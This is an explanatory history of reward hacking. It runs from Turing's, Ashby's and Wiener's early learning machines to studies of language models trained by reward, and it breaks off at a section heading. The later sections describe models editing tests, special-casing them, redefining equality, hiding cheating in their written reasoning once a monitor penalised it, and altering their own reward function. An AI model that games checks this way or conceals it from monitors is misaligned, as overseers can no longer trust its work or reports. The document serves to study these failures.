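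Turing added a precaution for this last stage. The teacher should also punish irrelevant choices, because the machine might otherwise become isolated in "a ring of irrelevant situations". In the lamp example, once the machine is cycling through states 3, 2 and 4, it can never return to state 1, whose entry stays blank. This is harmless when the ring is the behavior being taught, but a large machine could also fall into a ring of states that have nothing to do with the lesson. It would make no right or wrong choices there, so a teacher who responds only to those would never give a signal, and the machine would never reach the states that still need teaching. A pain signal erases the tentative entries that keep the machine in the ring, which lets it wander again.

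This is a practical warning about training by reward and punishment. It describes a machine that stops making progress. A machine going round an irrelevant ring receives no pleasure signals, so it has not found an unintended way to get them.

Turing called his method "perhaps a little disappointing" because it was not close enough to the way people teach a child. Copeland and Proudfoot agree that his search for teaching methods did not succeed, and note how much intelligence the method required of the trainer. By the time Turing gave the first useful pleasure signal, he knew the machine's hidden states and had decided on every entry he wanted, so the signals were a slow way to put a finished design into the machine. Copeland and Proudfoot attribute later successes in training networks to small adjustments, whereas Turing's machines allowed only all-or-nothing changes. Ellson's magnets had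 changed strength gradually thirteen years before Turing's work.

Turing hoped to do better with a real computer. He wanted to program both the pupil machine and a definite "teaching policy" into it, let them run for some time, and then interrupt, like an inspector of schools, to check the pupil's progress. He had started by hand but found the work "altogether too laborious". Almost no electronic computers existed in 1948, and by the time he had proper use of one, at Manchester, his interests had moved to the growth of living things.

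Half a century later, Rouly described working versions in *Artificial Intelligence Using P-Type Unorganised Machines*. In one experiment, P-type programs controlled 255 simulated mice, which had to follow a smell to whichever of four feeding stations was active. A reduction in hunger counted as pleasure. Most of the mice starved, after an average of about 2,900 movements. Three survived for around 20,000, until Rouly had to end the run, and their stored entries showed that they had learned to stay near the food and not to explore. Rouly sees only a loose likeness between the P-type and today's reinforcement learning.

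### Reward and punishment in 1950

Turing returned to the subject in his 1950 paper on whether machines can think. He estimated that writing a program to match an adult mind would take too long, even for sixty people working for fifty years. He proposed instead writing a simple program like a child's mind and educating it. If one child machine learned badly, the experimenter would change it and try again, in a sort of evolution in which the experimenter's judgement replaced natural selection.

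Turing explained how reward and punishment could form part of this education. The machine must be built so that events shortly before a punishment signal are unlikely to be repeated, while a reward signal makes the events that led up to it more likely to recur. This specification contains both halves of the law of effect, though Turing did not name Thorndike. He added that the definition did not assume the machine had feelings. He reported that he had taught one such machine a few things, but by a method too unorthodox to count as a real success. Copeland and Proudfoot identify the machine as a P-type.

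Turing then argued that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. His example was a child who has to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" through yes-or-no questions and receives a blow for every no. Turing wrote that the child "would probably feel very sore indeed". For a rough estimate, suppose a passage has 1,000 letters and each is equally likely to be any of the 26. Even with the best possible questions, the child needs about 4.7 answers per letter, or 4,700 in all. If half the answers are no, the child receives more than 2,000 blows.

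He concluded that the teacher also needs "unemotional" channels. Rewards and punishments could first teach the machine to obey orders in a symbolic language, and the teacher could then give most lessons as orders. In one of his examples, the machine accepts as established facts that everything the teacher says is true and that the teacher has said "Do your homework now". It combines the two and starts its homework.

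Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be often "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it, but still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He described learning as a search for behaviour that would satisfy the teacher "or some other criterion". He thought there were probably a very large number of satisfactory solutions, so it made sense to look for one at random.

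## Why did no one before 1950 warn that a machine might exploit its reward?

The learning machine in Turing's 1950 paper searches for behaviour that satisfies its teacher, but Turing did not warn that it might do so without learning the lesson. Three others wrote about machines of this kind in the same years: Ashby, who built the homeostat; Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who named cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines); and Grey Walter, a British physiologist who built small wheeled robots. Ashby came so close to giving this warning that it is barely true to say no one did.

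### Ashby's selfish machine

Turing worried about thinking machines, but he did not connect the danger with the rewards used to train them. In the 1950 paper, he considered the objection that such machines would have dreadful consequences, and replied that people who felt this way needed consolation more than argument. In a talk the next year, he said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, because they would soon surpass human abilities.

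Ashby did make such a connection. In *Design for a Brain*, an article in the December 1948 issue of *Electronic Engineering*, he described the homeostat and then imagined a far more capable machine built on the same principle. He thought its most serious danger might be its "selfishness". It would judge an action by how the results affected the machine, whether or not they benefited anyone else. Its owners would train it to serve them, but it would recover from this training as its powers grew. If they used it to plan the economy, its plans would gradually favour its own power supply and its need for valves (vacuum tubes). People would agree to bury it for safety and to lock its power switch in the "on" position. It would issue so many orders that they might not notice the valve factories had begun to deliver straight to the machine.

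This passage is nearly a full precursor of the idea of reward hacking. Balance worked much like a reward for the homeostat. Ashby separated what is good for the machine from what its owners want, imagined a machine that acts on the difference, and presented the danger as general to machines of this type. The reward is the weakest match, because nobody in his story offers the machine balance in return for good plans, as von Osten offered carrots for sums. The machine abandons its training and acts for its own good, whereas the litter robot keeps doing exactly what earns it points. Ashby also treated the prospect lightly, suggesting that the simplest way to find out how it would end was to build the machine and see.

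### Wiener's genie and monkey's paw

In *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener sketched a learning mechanism that sums an animal's pleasures and pains into a single quantity. A rise in the total strengthens whatever the nervous system is doing at the time, and a fall weakens it. He saw no reason a computing machine could not learn in a similar way. He also remarked that a species whose pleasures did not match what kept it alive would die out, but that the mechanism would still give it a definite pattern of conduct until then. Thorndike had already described this gap between what satisfies an animal and what is good for it. Wiener discussed both the gap and learning computers, but he did not ask what would happen if an engineer chose a computer's pleasures badly.

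Two years later, in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) used two old stories to warn about machines that make decisions. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death at work. In the *Arabian Nights*, a fisherman opens a sealed bottle and releases an angry genie. Wiener wrote that a decision-making machine that cannot learn will be "completely literal-minded", like the paw, while one that can learn, like the genie, "will in no way be obliged" to decide as people would have done. He advised against letting any machine decide human conduct until someone had examined the laws by which it acts.

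Most people quote the wording of the revised 1954 edition of Wiener's book. Steve Heims, who has written a study of Wiener's life and work, says in an introduction to a 1989 reprint that the 1950 and 1954 editions differ significantly, although several chapters are essentially the same. A phrase quoted from the revised edition may therefore not date from 1950.

Reward hacking combines traits of Wiener's two kinds of machine. The litter robot learns, like the genie, but it learns to follow its scoring rule to the letter, like the paw. Wiener described only machines that cannot learn as literal-minded, so he overlooked a machine that learns to take its reward literally. His stories also lack a reward, since nobody trains the paw or the genie.

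Most of his early warnings were about people. He compared automatic machines to slave labour and predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke". He feared his work would concentrate power in a few hands. He wrote that a machine's danger to society comes "from what man makes of it", and thought armies and corporations were as dangerous as metal machines if their owners asked them the wrong questions. This broad idea of a machine would include a bounty office like the one in Hanoi, which makes his warnings easier to compare with reward hacking.

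### Robots that went for the light

Grey Walter's machines could also have prompted a warning, because their behaviour was sometimes plainly misdirected. His "tortoises" had two motors, a light sensor and a shell that closed a switch when it bumped into something. According to Boden's *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises*, their circuits amounted to only two nerve cells. In the dark, the steering turned at full speed while the tortoise crept forward, so that it searched in all directions. Moderate light switched the steering off, and the tortoise drove towards the lamp. Strong light switched the steering back on at half speed, which turned the tortoise away. At a scientific meeting in the 1950s, a tortoise amused the audience by heading for women's legs, presumably because their nylon stockings reflected the light.

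Boden also repeats a story about an electrical dog made for the New York World's Fair of 1939. It was supposed to sense heat, rush at visitors and bite their calves. Days before the opening, it detected the lights of a passing car through an open door, ran at them and ended up under the wheels. If the story is true, the dog's makers had used heat as a proxy for visitors, and the dog chased a different source of heat.

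But neither machine had learned this behaviour, and neither received a reward for it. In 1950 Grey Walter did build a learning circuit, CORA, which he could connect to a tortoise. If he blew a whistle just before each flash of light, the tortoise learned to approach at the whistle alone. This was Pavlovian learning, in which the light came whatever the tortoise did, so the tortoise had no reward to earn in the wrong way.

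The people who had designed machines to learn from the results of their acts, such as Stephens, Ellson and Turing, left no comparable warning. A full answer must explain both why no one saw a reward-trained machine exploit its reward and why so few people imagined one doing so. An explanation of one may not explain the other.

### Few acts and known answers

Most of the early machines could do so few things that they were unlikely to surprise anyone. Ellson's pendulum could touch three magnets, Ross and Smith's mechanical rat had two branches at each fork, and Bennett and Ward's circuit had two lamps. Ellson's reward was also not hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, because the machine rewarded only touching magnet Z, which was the only outcome Ellson wanted.

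Ashby's homeostat was less limited. Each of its four units had a switch with 25 positions, which gave 390,625 possible wirings (25 × 25 × 25 × 25), and Ashby could not tell in advance which one it would settle on. But a large number of possible acts is dangerous only when some of them earn the reward and fail the task. Ashby wanted only balance, so any wiring that produced it was as good as another.

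A shortage of real examples also does little to explain why people did not imagine the problem. Skinner saw the difficulty by imagining a man who raised his blood pressure by sticking a pin in his arm. The cleaning robots that Amodei and colleagues used as examples in 2016 were imaginary too.

The builders usually knew the right answer before training began. Ellson chose magnet Z, and Turing planned every entry in his machine. A teacher who knows each correct step can refuse to reward anything else. Turing also gave the signals himself, which might seem safer still, because a person can notice a trick and withhold the reward.

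It made little difference whether a person or a machine delivered the reward. Von Osten handed Hans the carrots himself, and the person who opened Thorndike's box Z accepted ever feebler licks, while Ellson's machine adjusted its magnets automatically and was safe. The protection came from knowing exactly what the right behaviour was and being able to recognise it.

Turing's plan to leave the training to a teaching program, with only occasional inspections, would have removed some of this protection. A teaching program can mark only what its programmer has set it to measure. Between inspections, the pupil might have learned to satisfy the marking rule in a way Turing did not want. He never ran the program, so the design most exposed to reward hacking was never tested.

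### Machines without a job

Hardly any of these machines did useful work. Stephens wanted to find out which explanations of learning could be built as machines. A. Walton described another conditioning machine in 1930 and, according to Cordeschi, intended it for demonstrations in introductory psychology. In 1937 Hull described model-building as a shortcut. Nobody could yet derive behaviour from physics, but a model that did what his postulates predicted would show that purely physical means can produce adaptive behaviour.

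A builder who wants a machine to behave like an animal may welcome an animal-like fault, whereas an owner who wants the litter picked up will not. Wiener and his colleague J. B. Wiesner had an engineer, Henry Singleton, make a three-wheeled cart with two light sensors, which they called the Moth when it sought light and the Bedbug when it fled. When they turned up the amplification, the cart swung more and more widely from side to side on its way to the lamp. They were pleased, because patients with an injured cerebellum show the same tremor when they reach for a glass of water. Wiener reported that the US Army Medical Corps photographed the cart to help teach neurologists.

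Some builders did see practical uses for their machines. Grey Walter pointed out that his designs could make a better self-directing missile, and Hull expected industry to take an interest in his. During the war, Wiener worked on anti-aircraft fire and the psychologist Kenneth Craik on gun aiming. However, these gun controls did not learn from reward. They worked by feedback, which corrects a movement while it is under way, as when a gun swings past its target and comes back. Cordeschi cites the psychologist O. H. Mowrer for the difference between feedback and the law of effect, by which reward changes what the learner does on a future occasion.

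The near-warnings fit this explanation well. Ashby imagined a machine that planned an economy, and Wiener imagined machines that made decisions for governments and businesses. Both had begun to think of machines with responsibilities, whose owners would care about the results and not only about how closely the machines resembled animals.

### Foresight and inner mechanism

In Thorndike's theory, animals do not foresee their rewards. Someone who believed this might naturally have thought that a cat could not cheat, and still less a pendulum, because cheating seemed to require the kind of cunning shown by Clara French's Newfoundland dog.

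This explanation has two faults. The first is that some of the theorists did allow for foresight. Tolman had evidence for it from latent learning, and Hull, the most ambitious of the machine builders, worked out a mechanism for it. As Cordeschi explains, Hull supposed that an animal in need makes a small internal response in preparation for its goal, and that the sensations from this response guide it to the goal. Hull listed this among the things that future machines should reproduce, but he did not warn that such a machine might exploit its reward.

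The larger fault is that reward hacking does not require foresight, since the law of effect also strengthens an act that an animal finds by accident. A reader of Thorndike in 1911 could have worked this out, so overall his theory made reward hacking easier to foresee.

The remaining explanation concerns Skinner's school, which had little interest in what went on inside the animal. Heims notes in *The Human Use of Human Beings* that academic psychology in North America was still mostly behaviourist when Wiener was writing about cybernetics. Skinner acknowledged in *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* (American Scientist, 1957) that studying the internal mechanisms behind hunger and satiation might require the techniques of "other scientific disciplines". He did not try to build a machine that learned, so he had no occasion to ask what one might do with a badly chosen reward.

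But looking only at outward behaviour was often enough to find the problem. Skinner saw that his subject had changed the volume of his arm by changing how he breathed. He also analysed a schedule that could starve a pigeon. A peck earned grain only if at least three minutes had passed since the previous peck, so pecking early restarted the clock. A bird that got slightly too little food grew hungrier and pecked more often, which earned it even less. A bird that got slightly too much pecked less often and earned still more. Skinner worked this out from just the rule and the record of pecks, and he corrected the drift by changing the length of the required pause.

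Hull, Ellson and Stephens built machines and knew how they worked inside, yet they said no more about bad rewards than he did. This suggests that indifference to inner mechanism was not the reason no one warned about them.

### A learning machine and a lever in the brain

The decades after 1950 provide a rough test, because the conditions changed one or two at a time. In 1951 Marvin Minsky, a graduate student, built a learning machine with Dean Edmonds. It had about 40 artificial nerve cells and simulated a rat in a maze. Each connection between cells passed a signal with some probability. When the simulated rat made a correct choice, motors turned knobs to make the connections that had just been active more likely to pass a signal next time.

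Minsky later told Jeremy Bernstein of *The New Yorker* that an accident in the design let several rats run in the maze at once. They affected one another, and when one found a good path the others tended to follow it. The machine could therefore surprise its builders, but Minsky described no exploit. It still had no practical task, and its builders wanted any path that reached the chosen end point.

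In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University in Montreal, reported that rats would press a lever for weak electrical stimulation of certain parts of the brain. Olds had noticed that one rat kept returning to the place where he had stimulated it. American Scientist reproduces a record from a later experiment, in which a rat pressed about 2,000 times an hour from shortly after noon until noon the next day, with three or four brief pauses. On the following day it slept for 20 hours, then resumed pressing at about the same rate.

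Researchers could now experiment on the brain's reward mechanism, and studies of other animals showed how far stimulation could separate reward from benefit. In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave hungry rats one hour a day with a lever for food and another for brain stimulation. Some of the rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the hour on stimulation that they would have starved. The experimenters had wired the lever to the brain to see what would happen, so the rats had not found a loophole in the task.

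Skinner welcomed Olds's discovery as an important step towards understanding the physiology of reinforcement. Neither he nor Olds is known for drawing a lesson from it about machines. The discovery opened the mechanism of reinforcement to study, which removed one supposed obstacle to a warning about machines, but this was not enough by itself to produce one.

### Wiener's purpose and Samuel's program

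The clear warning came from Wiener, first in a 1959 talk to scientists and then in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He argued that people may understand a machine's actions too late to stop them, as a driver who reacts slowly may hit a wall before braking, so he wanted understanding of machines to keep pace with their performance. If people cannot interfere once a machine has started, he wrote, they had better be sure that the purpose put into it is the one they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

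He now applied the story of the monkey's paw, which grants wishes literally, to machines that learn. His example was a machine trained on war games. If the rules for victory in the game differ from what a country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of the country's survival. His argument meets all four parts of the test for a precursor: a learner shaped by success, a gap between the score and the purpose, an imagined case in which the machine exploits that gap, and a general statement about machines.

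Several conditions had changed between Ellson's pendulum and the time Wiener wrote. Wiener's main example was a program by Arthur Samuel of IBM that learned to play checkers (draughts) well enough to beat Samuel himself. Checkers has a vast number of possible games, the program looked several moves ahead, and Samuel could not have told it the right move in every position. Wiener also expected people to use such programs for practical work. Samuel was unconvinced, and wrote in a reply the same year that "a machine is not a genie" and that nothing comes out of it that people have not put in.

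Samuel's answer is true of the litter robot, whose owner wrote the whole scoring rule, but it doesn't protect the owner, as Samuel's own program shows. The program adjusted its formula for evaluating positions so that each evaluation came closer to the one a few moves later, and it received no separate reward for winning. A formula that gave every position the same value would have been perfectly consistent but useless for play. Samuel guarded against this by giving the number of pieces a large fixed weight. The program still got worse at times when it played against itself, and Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto suggest in their textbook on reinforcement learning that it may have been finding formulas that were consistent but had little to do with winning.

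### Eurisko and the bicycle

In 1983 Douglas Lenat described an exploit he had observed in his program Eurisko, which used rules of thumb to discover new concepts and could also create new rules. Each rule had a score for its worth, which rose when the rule contributed to a valuable discovery. One new rule climbed almost to the highest possible score, and at first Lenat could not see why. The rule was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made a valuable discovery.

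Eurisko produced new rules mostly by altering old ones, and this one succeeded without foresight because the scoring system gave credit to any name on the list. Lenat had written the program because he did not know which rules would prove useful. He also could not simply add a safeguard, because the rules could change most of the program, including the safeguards. He eventually put a small part of the code where the rules could not alter it.

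In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a distant goal. At each step it could push the handlebars left, right or not at all, and lean left, right or not at all. These nine options allow about 3.5 billion sequences in ten steps. The program would have taken far too long to reach the goal by chance, so they used shaping, a method borrowed from psychology, and rewarded it for riding towards the goal. At first they did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles near the start.

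A simplified example shows why the bicycle was rewarded for circling. Suppose the goal is 1,000 metres from the start, and the bicycle earns one point for each metre it moves closer and loses none for moving away. If it circles the start at a distance of 30 metres, its distance from the goal falls from 1,030 metres to 970 and rises again on every lap. Each lap earns 60 points, so 17 laps earn 1,020, more than the 1,000 for riding straight to the goal. Circles of the right size are also very stable on a bicycle, which made them easy to learn.

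The remedy is to charge for moving away. If D is the distance to the goal, the reward for each step should be

D before the step − D after the step.

The 60 points gained on one half of the lap then cancel the 60 lost on the other. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that progress rewards built this way do not change which behaviour is best, provided they are adjusted when later rewards count for less. They also mentioned a football-playing robot that earned a reward for touching the ball and learned to vibrate next to it.

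The boat race described at the start of this history followed in 2016. OpenAI's program found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire and ran into other boats, yet on average it scored about 20 per cent more than human players. The researchers knew they wanted the boat to finish the race, but the game gave points for hitting targets and none for progress round the course.

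### What had changed

The table shows which of the five conditions had changed in each main case since the machines and animals of the 1930s and 1940s.

| Case | Many possible acts | Right behaviour not known in advance | A job, real or expected | Looks ahead to results | Inner mechanism newly studied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky's machine, 1951 | Yes | In part | No | No | No | A surprise, but no exploit described |
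| Olds and Milner's rats, 1954 | No | No | No | No | Yes | Reward without benefit |
| Wiener's warning, 1960 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | A general warning |
| Lenat's Eurisko, 1983 | Yes | Yes | In part | No | No | An exploit |
| The bicycle, 1998 | Yes | In part | No | In part | No | An exploit |

The best remaining explanations for the lack of incidents are that the machines had few possible acts and that their builders knew the right answer. Both exploits came from programs that had many possible acts and whose builders could not specify each correct step. Minsky's machine shows that a wide choice of acts is not enough by itself to produce an exploit. The bicycle's builders knew the goal as well as Minsky did, but they also rewarded partial progress, and that reward could be exploited.

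The fact that early learning machines did no practical work better explains the absence of warnings than the absence of incidents. Ashby and Wiener both wrote their warnings about machines at work, but the bicycle exploited its reward without doing any practical work. The machines' supposed lack of foresight is not a good explanation, because Eurisko's rule exploited its reward without foresight. Skinner's indifference to inner mechanism may explain why he did not write about learning machines, but it cannot explain why the people who built them gave no warning.

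These conclusions are inferred from fewer than a dozen machines, and several conditions changed together from one case to the next. The later cases are also not a fair sample, because people retell the stories of programs that exploited their reward and forget the many that learned their task. The lack of a published warning is weak evidence that no one gave one. Turing's 1948 report was not published for twenty years, and an engineer's note about a machine that had earned its reward the wrong way would have been even less likely to be published.

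## How well does the old theory describe AI systems trained by reward today?

Thorndike's law of effect closely describes a single step in the training of a modern AI system, but it describes the finished system less well. A language model, a program that writes text a word or part of a word at a time, can start or stop cheating because of one sentence in its instructions, without being rewarded for the change.

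### One step of training

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of human writing. Training by reward then starts from this pretrained model, and the reward goes to each complete response, as *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) explains. In its basic form, one step goes like this:

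1. The developer gives the model a prompt, such as a programming problem.
2. The model writes several responses. It picks its words partly at random, so the responses differ.
3. A scoring program gives each response a reward, r. This might be 1 if the code passes a set of tests and 0 if it fails.
4. The training program subtracts a baseline, b, which is often the average reward of those responses.
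5. It then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what the model writes. Each response becomes more or less likely in proportion to r − b.

If one response in four passes, the average reward is 0.25. The successful response then counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the rule in the form that Ronald Williams published in 1992, under the name REINFORCE:

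change in parameters = α × (r − b) × e

Here α is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The last term, e, is the direction to move the parameters to make that response more likely (the gradient of the logarithm of its probability). Researchers call this a policy gradient, because a policy is a complete way of behaving. Newer methods use the same basic rule and mostly add limits on how far one step can move the model.

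The rule also works for Thorndike's imaginary cat, which can claw a loop, squeeze at the bars or bite them. Each act has a score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. All three acts start at a probability of 1/3, and only clawing earns the reward of 1, so the average reward is 1/3. With α set to 1, if the cat claws the loop and escapes, the probability of clawing rises from 33 to 49 per cent. If it instead squeezes and fails, the probability of squeezing falls to 26 per cent, and that of clawing rises to 37 per cent although the cat has not tried it.

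### The update beside the law

| Part of the update | Counterpart in Thorndike's 1911 law | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The situation | A prompt can contain instructions |
| Response | The act the animal happened to make | A response may run to thousands of words |
| Reward, r | Satisfaction or discomfort | A developer chooses how to calculate it |
| Baseline, b | None | A reward below the average weakens the response |
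| Step size, α | None | The developer sets it |
| Direction, e | The connection between situation and act | One step changes parameters that also affect other prompts |

Thorndike held that greater satisfaction produces a greater change, and in training a larger reward likewise produces a larger update. *The Emergence of Grammar through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces psychology's mathematical models of reward back to his law. One of these models adds up the payoffs that each behaviour has earned, much like the earlier procedure for the cat. Harley used it in evolutionary game theory in 1981, and Roth and Erev used it in economics in 1995.

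The baseline makes the biggest difference. In the earlier procedure, every escape strengthened clawing, however often the cat had escaped before. Under the policy gradient, if all the responses to a prompt earn 1, the average is also 1 and the policy stays the same. Such a learner would have learned nothing from the free food that Skinner gave his pigeons, since each meal would have equalled the average whatever the bird did.

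Credit assignment within a response is cruder, since several methods give every word the same credit. If a response contains a correct program and a needless apology, the update strengthens both, and the strengthened apology is a superstition in Skinner's sense. The apology will also appear in failed responses, so over many samples the effects tend to cancel. One widely used method, PPO, trains a second model to estimate how well the response is going at each word. This allows finer credit but takes more computer memory.

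### The case for the pigeon

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who developed much of modern reinforcement learning, took ideas directly from animal psychology. Sutton had studied the subject as an undergraduate, and told the journalist Ben Crair that he had been "mining the psychological literature for animals". Their programs needed search, to try different actions, and memory, to link an action with the situation in which it had been rewarded. Sutton called the result "basically instrumental learning", another name for operant conditioning. *Why we should thank pigeons for our AI breakthroughs* (Crair, 2025) concludes that the learning behind advanced AI is much more like a pigeon's than a human's.

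Ed Wasserman, who led the recent study of pigeons that would not settle on one sequence of pecks, similarly said that AI uses "the same system or an equivalent system" as the pigeons in another experiment. University of Iowa's *In some ways a pigeon’s peck can mirror high tech* (2023) describes that experiment. Four pigeons saw patterns of lines or rings and pecked one of two buttons to sort them into categories. A correct peck earned a pellet. No pattern appeared twice, and no rule that a person could state separated the categories. The birds began at about 50 per cent correct and reached an average of 68 per cent over hundreds of tests.

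The experiment shows that a pigeon can learn a hard classification by trial and error, but not that a computer and a pigeon do so by the same mechanism, since different learning rules can produce the same rise in accuracy. The update rule and Sutton's account of where he got the idea are better evidence for the comparison.

The comparison also leaves out much of what happens in training. Early language models such as GPT-3 were pretrained on ordinary text, in which the next word served as the correct answer, whereas a pigeon finds out only whether its own peck was rewarded. Crair wrongly describes these models as trained on data that people had labelled, and treats this as a simpler kind of association. Crair's other main example is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It began with no knowledge of how people play and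 reached superhuman strength within 40 days. But it also used the rules of Go to look ahead at possible moves, which is closer to Tolman's rat with its mental map than to Thorndike's cat.

Crair allows for some of this, reporting that Sutton believes animals build models of the world and plan with them. Wasserman and the biologist Johan Lind also accept that instinct and emotion affect behaviour. Crair points out that pigeons can suffer, and denies that chatbots can. Whether they can suffer matters for how people should treat them, but not for whether pigeons and chatbots learn by the same rule.

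### What the puzzle box lacked

Reward can strengthen only what a learner already does sometimes, which is why Skinner had to wait for a rat's first press. A pretrained model was trained on many programs, including some that cheat. Suppose it writes code to fool a test once in every 1,000 responses. In a training run of 100,000 responses, it will do so about 100 times, and each attempt that works will earn the full reward. A program that typed random letters would almost never produce such code.

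Behaviourists knew that animals come to an experiment with habits, though the Brelands complained that their colleagues forgot it. But no animal brought anything like the range of acts that these AI systems bring to training, and the law of effect does little to predict which of those acts a learner will try first.

Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, argue that models can also improve without reward, as Tolman's rats did. They had models answer questions, trained them on their own unchecked answers, and then rewarded correct ones. The unrewarded stage raised the average score of one model, Llama 8B, on six sets of mathematics problems from 9.4 to 22.3 per cent. The model reached 40.6 per cent when rewarded from the start and 41.3 per cent with the two stages. Across six models, the two stages outperformed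 reward alone by 0.4 to 3.1 percentage points.

The likeness to Tolman's work is loose. In the unrewarded stage, the researchers give every response a value of 1 in the term that normally compares it with the average. This treats every answer as a good one, so it resembles Skinner's free food more than a maze without food. Their proof that this helps also assumes that the model already tends to prefer better answers. The result shows that a model can have abilities that its scores don't reflect, but those abilities more likely come from pretraining.

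A second novelty is that the reward may itself come from a trained model. People cannot score millions of responses, so they compare pairs, and a reward model learns to predict which response they would prefer. It gives each response a score, and the predicted probability that people prefer A to B is

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)),

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of two points gives 88 per cent. During training, the score takes the place of the food. It is a proxy for people's choices, which are in turn a proxy for what is good for them. Wang and colleagues describe how a model can raise its score through an authoritative tone or neat formatting, because people often favoured these in the comparisons.

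Developers often keep a frozen copy of the model from before reward training and subtract a penalty from the reward as the new version drifts away from it. This penalty, which had no equivalent in Thorndike's work, discourages strange responses that happen to score well. Many developers have dropped it when training models to solve problems whose answers a program can check. If the program checks only the answer, a model that guesses correctly and invents its working earns as much reward as one that solves the problem. Clever Hans, the horse that appeared to do arithmetic, was similarly rewarded with carrots for correct answers he hadn't calculated.

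The third new feature is that many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning sometimes discusses the task and how it will be graded, so researchers can read an apparent plan to cheat before the model carries it out. In 2025 Baker and colleagues used a second model to detect such plans. When they made its output part of the reward and trained the agents hard enough, the agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid it. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues later found that such concealment can arise even if the penalty applies only to the model's final actions, as reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026).

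A behaviourist could have predicted both results without assuming any wish to deceive. Reasoning that revealed the cheat earned less reward, so it became rarer, while the cheat itself was still rewarded. In the later experiment, the penalty probably affected both the reasoning and the final action, because the update spreads credit across the whole response.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

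*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives models programming tasks that they cannot complete honestly, to measure how often they cheat. Each task has a written specification and a set of tests altered to contradict it. In one example, the model must write a function that recognises prime numbers, but a test requires the function to reject 7. Any program that passes must violate the specification, so the pass rate is the cheating rate. The benchmark contains two altered versions of each of 103 short, difficult problems and 349 repairs to real software.

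OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the repairs when one expected result was wrong, and on 54 per cent when two tests contradicted each other. On the short problems with one wrong result it cheated on only 2.9 per cent. These rates came with strict instructions to stop and report any flawed test. Zhong and colleagues identified four methods:

- Some models edited the tests, against explicit orders.
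- Some wrote code that recognised the test and returned the answer it expected.
- Some redefined "equals" so that a comparison always came out true.
- Some counted how often the tests had called a function and gave a different answer the second time.

The law of effect predicts the general result, since a model rewarded in training for passing tests should tend to do whatever passes them. Skinner's operant also fits, because editing the test and fixing the program have the same effect on the score. The theory also fits two smaller findings. Letting models resubmit after a failure raised the average cheating rate on the contradictory repairs from 33 to 38 per cent, much as animals vary their behaviour more when they expect less food. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them but left the other three methods open. Similarly, a thicker lever stopped Skinner's rats from gnawing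 it but could not stop them from falling on it.

The effect of wording is harder to explain. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time with the loosest instructions and 1 per cent with the strictest. The stricter instructions reduced the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, from over 85 per cent to 33 per cent. Letting models stop and ask for human help on the software repairs reduced GPT-5's rate from 54 to 9 per cent, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

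Turing's 1950 proposal to train a machine first by reward and then mostly by orders comes closer to describing how today's models follow instructions than behaviourist theory does. A behaviourist might call an instruction a signal, like a light that shows a rat when the lever works. But the rat has to learn what the light means by pressing the lever with the light on and off, while a model responds to instructions it may never have seen before.

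Ozer and Nti (2026) ran a similar experiment on newer models in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, using 20 small tasks that each had one false test among five. Two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6, Qwen and DeepSeek cheated in 86, 69 and 65 per cent of attempts. These three noticed the contradiction in their written reasoning 95 per cent of the time but clearly reported it only 27 per cent.

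These rates partly reflect the instructions. Ozer and Nti told the models to follow the specification, but also said that passing all the tests would complete the task, and the only thing they prohibited was changing the test file. This left unclear which instruction took priority. When the researchers added a sentence giving priority to the specification, none of the seven models they tried cheated in any of 280 attempts.

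They had also asked the models directly whether they would take shortcuts in various work dilemmas. GPT-5.6 never chose a shortcut, yet it had the highest cheating rate of the original five models. This would not have surprised Skinner, because answering a question about cheating and writing a program are different acts, and a trainer can reward honest answers without rewarding honest code.

None of these experiments involved training the models. Like tests on an animal that somebody else raised, they can show what a model does but not which rewards made it do so. Studies that train models give more direct evidence. Zhong and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which Denison and colleagues trained language models on simple tasks that were easy to cheat on. In more complex settings, the models sometimes altered their own reward function and tried to avoid detection. Vaid cites two papers from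 2025, Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* and *School of Reward Hacks*, as further evidence that cheating learned on some tasks can spread to unrelated ones.

Thorndike and Skinner both expected a habit to carry over to similar situations. A rat that has learned to press one lever will probably press another that looks like it. The theory is less useful for predicting what a model will treat as similar. Rewriting a reward function looks nothing like cheating that earned reward on an easy task, and a person sees the connection only by describing both as ways to get a high score without doing the task as intended.

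### Cheating by example

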